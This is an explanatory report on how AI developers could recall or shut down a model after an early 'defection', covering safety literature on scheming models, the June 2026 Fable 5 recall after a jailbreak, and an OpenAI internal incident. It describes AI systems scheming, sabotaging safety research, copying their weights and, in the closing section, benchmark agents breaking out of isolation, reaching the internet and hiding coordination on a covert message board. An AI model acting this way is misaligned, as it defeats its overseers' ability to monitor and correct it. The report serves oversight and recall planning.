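# Shutdown, rollback and recall: preparing to act on an early AI defection

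## Why a warning is worth little without a way to act on it

Many of the AI models that companies now sell work as agents. Given a task, they write and run software, look things up and send messages for hours with little supervision. Researchers in AI safety worry that a capable agent might come to pursue aims its developer never intended, and might resist correction so that it can keep pursuing them. The standard remedy for a dangerous car or medicine is a recall. Recalling an AI model that had turned against its operators, and doing it fast enough to matter, would depend on computers, contracts and legal authority as much as on the science of AI. The main real cases to learn from so far are the 2026 recall of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's shutdown of a research model after an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

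An *early defection* is an AI system acting against its operators' intentions, in a way that people can notice, before AI systems could win a wider conflict. An example would be a model that tries and fails to copy itself to an outside server. In a *correlated defection*, many AI systems turn against their operators at about the same time. Much of the literature calls an early defection a "warning shot", in the hope that it will come before a correlated one and that people will learn from it.

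If an AI system defects early, people find out that their safety methods have failed while the failure is still small. They can then withdraw the system from use everywhere it runs, look for the same fault in models built the same way, and hold back its successors. If they cannot do these things, or need a year to agree on them, the system keeps running and developers deploy newer ones alongside it. When a correlated defection comes, people are hardly better off than if they had noticed nothing.

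### Why some systems might defect early

Saying that an AI system "expects" or "judges" something is shorthand for saying that it models the results of its actions and chooses actions based on those results. The argument that a system might defect early doesn't require more than that.

An AI may defect early because it misjudges its chances. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cold Takes, 2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a model named Alex, which behaves well because its trainers reward whatever looks good to them. She writes that Alex might miscalculate and try to seize power or undermine human control before it can succeed. Joe Carlsmith argues more generally in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that weaker systems are worse at foreseeing correction, so they more often misbehave where people will catch and correct them. Also, if many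 systems face the same choice, the first to defect will tend to be the one that most overrates its chances. Bad judgement probably goes with limited ability, so early defectors should be among the easier ones to beat.

The other reason is that developers keep replacing old models with new ones, so a system with aims of its own may not get a later chance to act. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris consider "schemers", AIs that hide their real aims behind good behaviour, with no more than about a 1% chance of ending up with significant control over the future. Such a system would gain by waiting only if a successor took power and was willing to serve the earlier system's goals. They doubt the second condition would hold, because two misaligned models may not share the same goals, especially if those goals are something like random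 draws from the many that would have produced equally good behaviour in training. They use this to argue that developers could make deals with an early schemer. The same reasoning also makes a desperate attempt less strange than it sounds, since a system that will be replaced before a better chance comes has little to gain by waiting.

Still, a 1% chance is a weak incentive. Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, assumes that an AI tries for power only if it sees some realistic prospect of success. But his account also covers smaller attempts, in which an AI interferes with a shutdown, copies itself out of the developer's computers, or helps another AI seek power. These are more likely to succeed than an attempt to take over the world, so an early defection is more likely to look like one of them.

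None of this makes early defection certain. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, who describe the incentive for it, also give the best counterexample, in a story that opens their paper. In March 2028, a misaligned model called CoCo-Q finds several security holes in its data centre but uses none of them, because no attempt seems worth the risk of getting caught. It quietly does a little sabotage in safety research, where people find the results hard to check. Nobody learns anything, and a more capable successor is released that December and then takes over. Carlsmith raises a more general worry in a footnote, that the awareness that lets a system see the benefits of power may be much the same as the awareness that lets it see how people would catch it. If so, the period of clumsy attempts could be very short or never occur.

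### Why the rest might move together

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the later stage in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagines AI systems that gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs, or an automated police system starts seizing resources when officials try to decommission it. People understand the danger in general terms, but they cannot tell how large it is and the remedies are expensive, so they may not respond until they get a clear warning. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". At that point, all the systems lose their reason to keep behaving at once. He expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery first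 becomes impossible.

This could happen without the systems conspiring, as long as they read the situation the same way. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky compares it to a civil war, where there are some signs beforehand but people start fighting quickly once they see a chance to act together and win. His scenario also includes scattered early incidents in which AI systems are caught stealing or lying, and the world keeps using AI regardless. If the systems are copies of one model, there is also a more mechanical reason for them to act together, since identical copies will tend to respond similarly to similar circumstances.

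People have less time to act on a warning than a picture of robot armies suggests. In reply to a comment under his post, Christiano wrote that failure would presumably come before AI systems could defeat a united humanity in open war, because there are easier ways to fail. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that once people have handed the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other options left, and the system they have built could stop them from undoing the change. A recall can help only until that point, which may come years before anyone would speak of a defeat.

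### What there is to stop

A trained model is a file of *weights*, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run the model. To start a running copy, a server loads the weights into its chips' memory and begins answering requests. A large service runs many copies at once and adds more as demand rises.

Karnofsky supposes that a future system able to do roughly the intellectual work of a human takes 10^30 computing operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computing used for training would then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. A company with the hardware to train such a system could therefore use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. These figures are assumptions from a forecasting report about a model arriving around 2036, not measurements.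 The ratio is what matters, because training takes so much more computing than running one copy that there will be a lot of copies.

Even a large number of AI copies would have a weakness, because they all come from one file and most of them sit in a small number of data centres. Karnofsky thinks that people who saw the danger clearly could shut those data centres down and drastically cut the number of AIs. He therefore expects hostile systems to look early for servers out of those people's reach, for instance by recruiting others to rent them. Cotra observes that a company can apply a software change to every copy of a model almost instantly. She is explaining how fast a model might improve, but a company could send an instruction to stop just as quickly.

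The instruction has to reach several places, though, and different people control them. The developer's own service is the simplest to shut off, because customers who use an app or a programming interface send requests to the developer's machines and never hold the weights, so the developer can refuse the requests. Cloud companies also resell access to other firms' models from their own data centres, and withdrawing a model there involves a second company's staff, systems and contracts. A developer can cut off every customer and still leave the model running in *internal deployment*, which is the developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not the public has access to it. Internal deployment may be more dangerous, because a model that writes the company's code and helps to build its successors works close to the weights and to the security systems that guard them. Anyone can download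 and run the weights of an *open-weight model*, and the developer cannot shut those copies down.

A model might also run in places where nobody deliberately deployed it. Carlsmith gives two extreme examples. In one, a laboratory notices that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In the other, a system has hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself onto them, and it may be very hard to remove. Most of the practical questions about recall concern cases between these two.

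Stopping every copy of a model still leaves the file containing its weights. Researchers will want to study a model that has defected, but somebody can also use the file to start it again. The model's work remains as well. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris mention that an early schemer might write insecure software so that later AIs could exploit it, and recalling the model doesn't fix software already in place.

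### The value of a warning as a product

All this fits into a small formula:

value of a warning = chance that an early defection occurs × chance that people notice and understand it × chance that they act in time × share of the harm that acting averts

The result is the fraction of the total risk that the warning removes. Nobody has measured any of the four factors, so the following figures are purely illustrative. Put the chance of an early defection at 0.5, the chance that people notice and understand it at 0.6, the chance that they act in time at 0.2 and the share of harm averted at 0.7. Then

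0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.042

and the warning removes 4.2% of the risk. If preparation raises the chance of acting in time from 0.2 to 0.8 and changes nothing else, the result is 16.8%.

The share of risk that a warning removes is the product of four factors, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The chance that people act matters most because it is the lowest, at one in five, and has the most room to rise. Perfect detection would raise the share of risk removed from 4.2% to only 7%. Even if an early defection were certain, detection perfect and the response completely effective, the warning would remove only 20% of the risk. If people were certain to act and the other three factors stayed the same, it would remove 21%.

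Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would probably call even a figure of 0.2 generous. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists AI systems that lied to their developers, tried to escape in laboratory tests or attempted blackmail to avoid modification. People once assumed that such events would alarm the world, but they drew little response. Each could be played down as rare, as the product of a contrived test, or as perhaps just the model playing a role. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the mere possibility that risky laboratory work caused COVID-19 should have been enough to stop the riskiest experiments, whatever the pandemic's origin. In August 2025 such work was still going on around the world largely unhindered. Their contrasting case is the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some officials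 already wanted to topple the government of Iraq, and the attacks gave them the occasion, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. People in a crisis turn to the plan that is ready, whether or not it fits, which is a reason to have a good one prepared.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, is similarly pessimistic but more systematic. It sets out eight conditions for a successful warning. The event must be likely, come early enough, make an impression, and be sudden and surprising. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development. A worked-out response must also be available, with advocates in a position to press for it. The essay concludes that quite possibly no event will meet all eight conditions. But it defines success as a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI. Withdrawing one model requires much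 less, so the essay's pessimism applies only partly to recalls. A developer can switch off its own product without public alarm if it sees the evidence in time, attributes it to the right model and has the means to act.

There is also reason to think that preparation could improve the third factor more easily than the others. Carlsmith stresses that research takes calendar time, so a warning that comes shortly before very capable systems may come too late for anyone to find a real solution. But he grants, in another footnote, that people can make some decisions quickly, such as a product recall. Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, suggests a test for what counts as quick enough in IST's *Q&A* (2026). She and two colleagues sort losses of control over AI into five levels of severity. Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether people can still reverse the situation,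 so acting in time means acting before level 4. At level 3, several warning signs may have converged, but operators can still correct course. At level 4, the system may be hiding its actions and working against the safety mechanisms.

The estimate of 0.7 for the last factor, the share of harm averted, may be too high. Carlsmith warns that recognising a problem is different from solving it. If one developer withdraws one model and its competitors go on running similar ones, most of the danger may remain. An estimate of 0.7 makes sense only if the recall also gives people more time and they use it well.

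### What the product hides

Multiplying the factors is correct if each one is a probability given that the earlier steps have happened. Errors arise when someone estimates the factors separately, or improves one and assumes that the others don't change.

Suppose that early defections come in two equally common kinds. People have a 0.9 chance of noticing the clumsy kind, but it looks so trivial that they have only a 0.1 chance of acting on it if they do. They have a 0.3 chance of noticing the serious kind, and a 0.3 chance of acting on it if they do. Averaged over both kinds, the chance of noticing is 0.6 and the chance of acting is 0.2, as before, and their product is 0.12. But the chance that people both notice and act is 0.09 for either kind, so the warning removes 3.15% of the risk instead of 4.2%. These numbers are invented too, but Yudkowsky and Soares complain of the same pattern: the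 events people see are the ones they find easiest to dismiss. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai (2025) similarly argue that layering safety techniques helps only to the extent that the techniques do not all fail under the same conditions. A developer has fewer independent layers than it thinks if its monitoring depends on the model being monitored and its shutdown procedure depends on that monitoring.

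Preparing a strong response can also affect when an AI defects, because systems that expect one may wait longer. Models learn from public text, so they may learn about a published recall policy that covers them. Christiano raised a version of this problem in 2019: if people get good at stopping small failures early, they may never see the medium-sized ones that would have alarmed them. Cotra describes how training could produce the problem. When the company in her story catches Alex, an AI, doing something egregious, it gives that behaviour a large negative reward, searches for similar cases and trains those away too. Visible misbehaviour falls sharply. But this training favours avoiding anything people could catch and punish, and they could not punish a swift, successful coup.

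This is a serious objection, and the formula at least shows how large the effect would have to be. With the chance of acting in time at 0.8, preparation leaves people worse off only if it pushes the chance of an early defection below 0.125, a quarter of its original value. That could happen, but both reasons for defecting early make it somewhat less likely. A system that misjudges its chances may also misjudge the response, and a system that its developer will retire in a few months anyway has little to lose from being withdrawn. The systems most likely to wait are those that judge well and expect their successors to share their goals, and CoCo-Q suggests that some of these would give no warning under any policy.

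Cotra's mechanism also depends on how the developer responds. She describes a developer that punishes the behaviour and continues with the same model. A developer that withdraws the model and keeps it unaltered for study puts no such pressure on it. The pressure returns if the developer then trains the next model until it passes the same tests. Carlsmith expects this to create false confidence, because people may conclude that the earlier problems came from a lack of intelligence. The objection is therefore stronger against quiet retraining than against recall.

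### The simplest policy

*Catching AIs red-handed* (2024), a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the most basic response, "catch-then-shut-down", in which a developer that catches its model trying to escape stops using it. "Escape" covers a model copying out its own weights, hacking the data centre or doing other harm that is hard to reverse. "Catching" means seeing the model act in ways that are strong direct evidence of a deliberate attempt. In the post's example, one copy of a model hides a weakness in security software, a second reviews the code and deliberately avoids writing tests that would expose it, and a third uses the weakness to try to gain full control of a machine. Any one of these actions might pass for a mistake, but all three together would not.

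A developer might release a model it suspects of scheming because, as Redwood Research points out, the suspicion may be slight. A company might begin with a 25% estimate that its model is scheming and lower it to 10% after some evidence. It could then reasonably focus on making sure it catches the model before any escape succeeds, and spend much less effort on ways to keep using it safely afterwards. Or the people in charge may disagree about the danger and settle on this plan as a compromise.

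Asking AI companies to shut down a model after catching it defecting sounds "absurdly weak", as the post puts it. Redwood Research still wanted companies to commit to this in advance, because it was not sure they would do it otherwise. A company may have to act fast, which is hard without preparation. Many people with a stake in the model will be deeply opposed to shutting it down, and without an established process it may be hard to overrule them. The post calls it only plausible that developers will adopt the plan, and it mostly discusses developers that keep running a model after catching it, some because they think stopping is more dangerous and some because they are reckless.

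One obstacle to a safety shutdown is that business customers are likely to want contracts that penalise the developer whenever the model is unavailable. The developer could then owe penalties on top of losing sales. Redwood Research suggests adding a clause that lets the developer cut off access, temporarily or permanently, if it finds evidence of an escape attempt.

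## Withdrawing a model from customers

A clause in a contract gives a developer the right to cut off its customers, but the developer also needs a way to do it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed a similar clause a year before Redwood Research did, as part of a much longer plan for restricting or withdrawing AI models already in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already published recommendations on deactivating AI systems that do not perform as intended. But O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on what a developer should do once a dangerous model is in use, and they modelled their plan on a NIST guide to handling computer security incidents. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke in general terms about the need for ways to recall dangerous models at a US Senate hearing in 2023, and Anthropic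 had to carry out such a recall in June 2026.

### Measures short of a full withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues use "deployment correction" to mean any restriction that a developer places on a model after customers have started using it. They list five kinds, which a developer can combine, and draw heavily on a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues. The examples in this table come from their list, and the last column adds what each kind presupposes.

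| Kind of measure | Examples | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain accounts, or keep access only for an approved list | Knowledge of who the users are |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour, or the number of users | A count of requests for each account |
| Limits on functions | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can take in at once, restrict how far it acts alone | Filters and settings that engineers have already tested |
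| Limits on purposes | Forbid high-stakes applications, or bar the model from browsing the web and using other software | Knowledge of what customers do with the model |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut power to its machines, destroy it, or forbid its return until outsiders approve | Control of every copy |

The milder measures matter because a developer whose only option is a shutdown will hesitate to use it. A shutdown hurts customers most, since it can break their products and drive them to a competitor. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on customer requests, and users respond by building agents that run for much longer. Somebody then uses these agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back a limit for everyone except critical customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services, and lifts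 it some months later.

Withdrawing a model from only some customers works only to the extent that it keeps attackers out. In another scenario, attackers use a leaked rival model to write prompts that get past a company's filters. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected. But the leaked model is also good at hacking, and attackers could use it to break into those customers' accounts and continue the attack, so the company withdraws its model from everyone.

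The paper divides the work into four stages: prepare, monitor, execute and recover. To prepare, a developer writes down who does what in an emergency, agrees on fallbacks with customers, and writes its right to restrict the model into their contracts. Monitoring means testing the model regularly while it is in use and following up on reports from users, outside researchers and the press. To execute a correction, staff judge how serious the problem is, stop it from spreading, move critical customers to an alternative and look for the cause. Recovery includes deciding whether to bring the model back. O'Brien and colleagues want outsiders to help test any repair, and set an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model known to be capable of catastrophic failure. Their plan does not cover open-weight models.

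Developers have since adopted much of this, especially the milder measures. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it gave Mythos 5 only to approved organisations. It equipped Fable 5, the version for general use, with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block risky requests. It also kept customers' prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to study misuse. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), written after the recall, Anthropic announced a new team to watch around the clock for reports of people bypassing its safeguards, and a draft scale, prepared with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, for rating how serious a bypass is. Fallbacks have become part of the product too. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page for a later version, lists the models that can take over a request when Fable refuses it.

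Customers sometimes object even to the milder measures. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic backed away from the limits the day after the release, when AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". O'Brien and colleagues had advised developers to tell customers in advance, in contracts and in public, that restrictions might come. Customers who discover an undisclosed limit become more suspicious of the next one, which may be more important.

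### The steps of a withdrawal

A withdrawal begins with a list of everywhere the model runs and everything that depends on it. Software reaches a model through an *endpoint*, a network address that accepts requests, and a popular model has many of them. GitHub (2026), a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, offered Fable 5 in ten places within its coding assistant Copilot, from code editors to a phone app. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, resells the model through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists two Bedrock endpoints, one of which uses different model names for requests that stay in the United States and requests that may go anywhere in the world.

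A developer can list its own endpoints and resellers, but it has much more trouble seeing its customers' customers, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. After the June recall, the law firm Greenberg Traurig published a guide for companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, in which it suggested reviewing model names, aliases and the rules by which software chooses a model. Some software adopts the newest model automatically, so a company might depend on Fable 5 without anyone there having chosen it. The firm also suggested asking whether a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model until the customer stopped it.

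The list should also include fine-tuned derivatives, which are versions made by training the model further, usually for a narrower job. A derivative may have its own name and its own weights, so blocking the original by name can leave the derivative running. The 2023 paper lists removing individual fine-tuned versions as one of its measures, but a developer can do this only if it has recorded which models were derived from which.

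The developer then cuts access to the model. Its own servers can return an error for any request that names the model. A reseller has to do the same in its own systems, and it may be slow or disagree. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to require any partner that holds the weights to comply with a decision to restrict the model.

When a developer refuses new requests to a model, most agents stop at their next step because they call the model again for each step of a task. But a program that an agent has already started can keep running without the model, and the passwords and access keys that the customer gave the agent still work. The developer usually can't cancel those keys because the customer controls them. Canceling them is routine cleanup after an ordinary product withdrawal, but if the model was hostile, customers need to do it at once because the model may have copied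 the keys elsewhere.

When a model is withdrawn, somebody has to redirect its work. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reported that running sessions began to fail when Fable 5 disappeared, while new requests quietly fell back to another model. Quiet switching keeps people working, but they may not know which model did which part of the job, which they would need to know after a defection. An error message makes the change obvious but stops the work. Greenberg Traurig suggested recording when access ended and which substitute took over. It also warned that a substitute may need a fresh review against a company's promises to customers, its own testing procedures or the rules of its industry. A bank with no approved substitute cannot redirect its work, even if a suitable model is available.

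Finally, the developer has to confirm that no copy of the model is still running. A failed request to an endpoint proves only that this endpoint refuses requests. To find a copy running behind some other address, the developer and its cloud partners have to check which machines still have the weights in memory and account for the computing each one is doing. Cloud companies already meter each customer's chip use for billing, as O'Brien and colleagues note. The meter would record a copy running under another customer's account, but that copy's usage would look like ordinary paid work.

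### The recall of June 2026

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, June 9. Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws in software better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the company restricted it to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. A source close to the company told the news site Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the release and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

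On Thursday evening Amazon, which resells Anthropic's models and is a major investor in the company, called administration officials about a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

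Officials spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm Eastern time, according to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a "national security threat" but gave no details. The models stayed up past the deadline.

The written directive arrived at 5:21 pm. It used export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners. It barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order did not apply to Americans, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.

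A restriction that O'Brien and colleagues would class among the milder ones thus became a complete withdrawal because Anthropic did not know its users' citizenship. An internet connection gives a rough location and a credit card shows a billing address, but neither establishes citizenship. When a business sends requests on behalf of its staff, the developer may not know who those people are. To collect this information beforehand, Anthropic would have had to check the identity of an enormous number of people, for a restriction that few would have predicted. A developer can restrict a particular group of users only if it already knows who belongs to that group, so it has to decide early which distinctions it might need.

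At 8:50 that evening, Anthropic posted a notice on its status page that it had suspended access. IsDown, a service that collects companies' outage notices, has a copy in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) records that at 9:26 pm AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions.

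Simon Willison (2026) reported in his blog post *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that he could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 pm, after both models had supposedly been withdrawn. He ran a script that sent the model the word "hi" about once a minute. The script received a greeting at 9:57 pm and, at 9:59 pm, an error that suggested using Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. The error came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive and almost nine hours after the telephone call.

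Anthropic was still arguing with officials for some of the 4 hours and 38 minutes, so the figure doesn't measure how long engineers take to switch off a model. Axios reported that Amodei and others told the administration that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could achieve the same result. The public record doesn't show whether the engineering took minutes or most of the evening. It does show that Anthropic's notice was premature by 69 minutes for at least one user, so confirming a withdrawal has to be a separate step from announcing it.

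Companies further down the chain reacted even later. Netlify, a web hosting company, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to AI models. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify first reported failing Fable 5 requests at 4:25 am on Saturday, nearly six and a half hours after Willison's script lost access. The delay didn't harm the recall, because the gateway depended on a service that had already closed. If a reseller running its own copy of the weights had reacted that slowly, the model would have stayed available all night.

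In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disagreed that a narrow potential jailbreak justified the recall. Every older and weaker model it later tested, down to its small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending their own systems would ask. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*, more than 100 cybersecurity experts were demanding a reversal by Monday, June 15, when Anthropic met Department of Commerce officials.

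A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order if it had fixed the bypass or paused access instead of dismissing the problem. On the published evidence, Anthropic was right that the bypass was minor, but the source has a point about procedure. Anthropic later built a temporary filter against this one technique, and offering it on Friday morning might have satisfied officials whose only other option was a total ban.

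### How the models came back

The government let Mythos 5 return first, approving access for a set of US organisations on June 26. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put these at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services on July 1, after 19 days.

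In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. However, the new classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

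This sequence is close to the recovery that O'Brien and colleagues describe, in which approved users regain access first, outsiders test the repair, and then everyone else regains access. But this repair was unusually easy, because Anthropic knew exactly which behaviour it had to stop and could do so with a filter around the model. If a model had defected, the fault would lie in its aims, and a filter against the last thing it tried would leave those aims in place.

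Access through cloud services returned less evenly. On June 30 Anthropic promised only to restore the model on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry "as quickly as possible". Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, tried the model on Bedrock on July 1 and published the results in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Requests through a US route worked, but a worldwide route returned errors, and a separate endpoint returned a message that the model did not exist in all five regions tested. Amazon has since confirmed that Fable 5 is available again on AWS, and GitHub re-enabled it in Copilot on July 1.

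Classmethod's test is also relevant to withdrawals. If one reseller's routes to a model can open at different times, they can also close at different times, so a single failed request would be weak evidence that the reseller had closed them all.

### What customers lost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but the evidence of what they lost is mostly anecdotal. Copilot's users lost Fable 5 in all ten places where it was available at once, but kept the other Claude models. At the media company Every, some staff had already changed how they worked, and one was handing whole projects to agents. On June 12, the day of the recall, Every held a live session on how to get the most out of Fable 5.

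Paying subscribers also got less than Anthropic had first offered. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* reported that subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on the model until July 7. After that, they would have to pay separately for what they used.

It is unclear whether the extra load caused errors on the substitute, Opus 4.8. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records a 12-minute fault on that model that began at 10:03 pm on June 12, four minutes after Willison's script lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic gave no cause for the fault, and the timing may be a coincidence, since IsDown's longer record (2026) lists six other incidents naming Opus 4.8 in the two weeks before the recall.

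None of this resembles the deaths or serious economic damage that O'Brien and colleagues feared a sudden shutdown could cause in some industries, probably mainly because the model was so new. They cite two earlier withdrawals, Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days, and note that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. Fable 5 also lasted three days. It had far more users, and Every's experience suggests that enthusiasts can come to rely on a model within a week, but few organisations could have rebuilt an important process around it in that time. The recall is therefore weak evidence of how customers would cope with losing a model they had used for a year.

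### If the model itself had been the danger

The recall is still better evidence than any written plan. It shows that a developer can remove its most capable public model from customers worldwide in one evening, with resellers cooperating, even when it thinks the reason is a bad one, and people could reasonably doubt that before June 2026.

The time before the written order is less encouraging. Willison's script failed nine hours after the telephone call, and nearly half of that time passed before the directive arrived. Bove, citing Politico, noted that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic also had a lot to lose, since it had filed confidentially for a public listing that month, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that the restrictions could put investors off. The evidence Anthropic had was weak and officials gave it few details, so this doesn't prove that the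 company would hold out against strong evidence of a defection, although early evidence of a defection might also look weak.

Fable 5 did nothing to prevent its own withdrawal, and Anthropic had no reason to expect it to, so the company could safely publish its statement while the model was still answering requests. A hostile agent with web access could have read that statement and used the remaining hour to copy files, save passwords or start programs that would keep running after it was withdrawn. With such a model, a developer would have to cut access first and explain afterwards, and customers would lose work in progress without warning.

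Limits on users would also be much less useful when the model is at fault, as in O'Brien and colleagues' third scenario. A user asks one copy of a model to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the copy intercepts other customers' requests and replaces them with pieces of its own task. An automatic safeguard closes the service to everyone except a few approved customers, but about 15% of their requests still get unrelated answers. The trouble starts between 1 and 2 am, and the security team needs until 5 am to work out what is happening. With the chief executive asleep, the team's leader follows the written plan and shuts the whole model down.

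Limiting access to trusted customers protects against bad users, but here the customers had done nothing wrong, and every copy still running gives the model another chance to act. The scenario assumes favourable conditions for the developer, with staff on duty, obvious symptoms and a plan that lets staff act alone, yet withdrawing the model still takes several hours. Afterwards the company refuses to bring back even its earlier models until it has checked them for the same behaviour. Anthropic, by contrast, could send people straight to Opus 4.8 because nobody suspected that model.

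The outside evidence for the June recall, such as AWS's notice and Willison's error message, concerns customers' access to the model and cannot show whether Anthropic was still running it on its own machines.

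## Shutting down a model inside its developer

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, an outsider with a simple script could tell to the minute when it stopped responding. Outsiders can't do that for a model that only the developer's staff use. The developer has to find every running copy itself, and several features of internal deployment make this harder than shutting down a public service.

A public model is usually one finished set of weights served through a known list of endpoints. Inside the developer, it may have dozens of related versions. Training produces a series of *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved at different points, and researchers start their own experiments from them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers can keep fine-tuning internal models, connecting them to other systems and splitting off new versions, without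 the release dates that divide a public product into clear stages. Each experiment also has an owner, who may have spent days of computing on it and will be reluctant to end it.

Internal models often run with fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper mention "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request. Some internal models can also read the company's code, start training runs or call on other AI systems. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal agent can sometimes change the machines it runs on, so staff may have to shut it down through systems it can alter.

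*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers publicly disclose how their internal models relate to their public ones, which tasks the internal models do, how those models are monitored, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These disclosures are meant to inform outsiders, but a company that can make them also has much of the information it would need to shut down a model in an emergency.

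### Warnings before the intrusion

The best-documented internal shutdown is OpenAI's, in July 2026. The company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. One of the models was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and the company never meant to release it. During the tests, each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment with no direct internet access.

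Most of the dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. CrowdStrike, a security company OpenAI brought in, helped validate the main findings, but the independent investigators who came later did not examine how OpenAI responded.

In late May an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board on one of the company's internal services. The team also noticed agents reaching the internet in runs where OpenAI had not allowed it. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the message board and moving through the network from there. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

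OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks models to hack, so signs of hacking can look like the test working as planned. A scanning alert alone doesn't show whether an agent is attacking its assigned target or the network around it, so somebody has to know what the test permits.

Late on July 4 the agents' activity overloaded and brought down the service that hosted the message board. The next day responders found an unauthorised user and signs that an intruder had administrator-level control. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. The tests resumed on July 7. On July 8 agents regained access to the internet and set up a new board.

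The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In effect, they treated the compromise as a server fault, repaired the server and gave it back to the same agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* described this history as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in the summary it published the same day.

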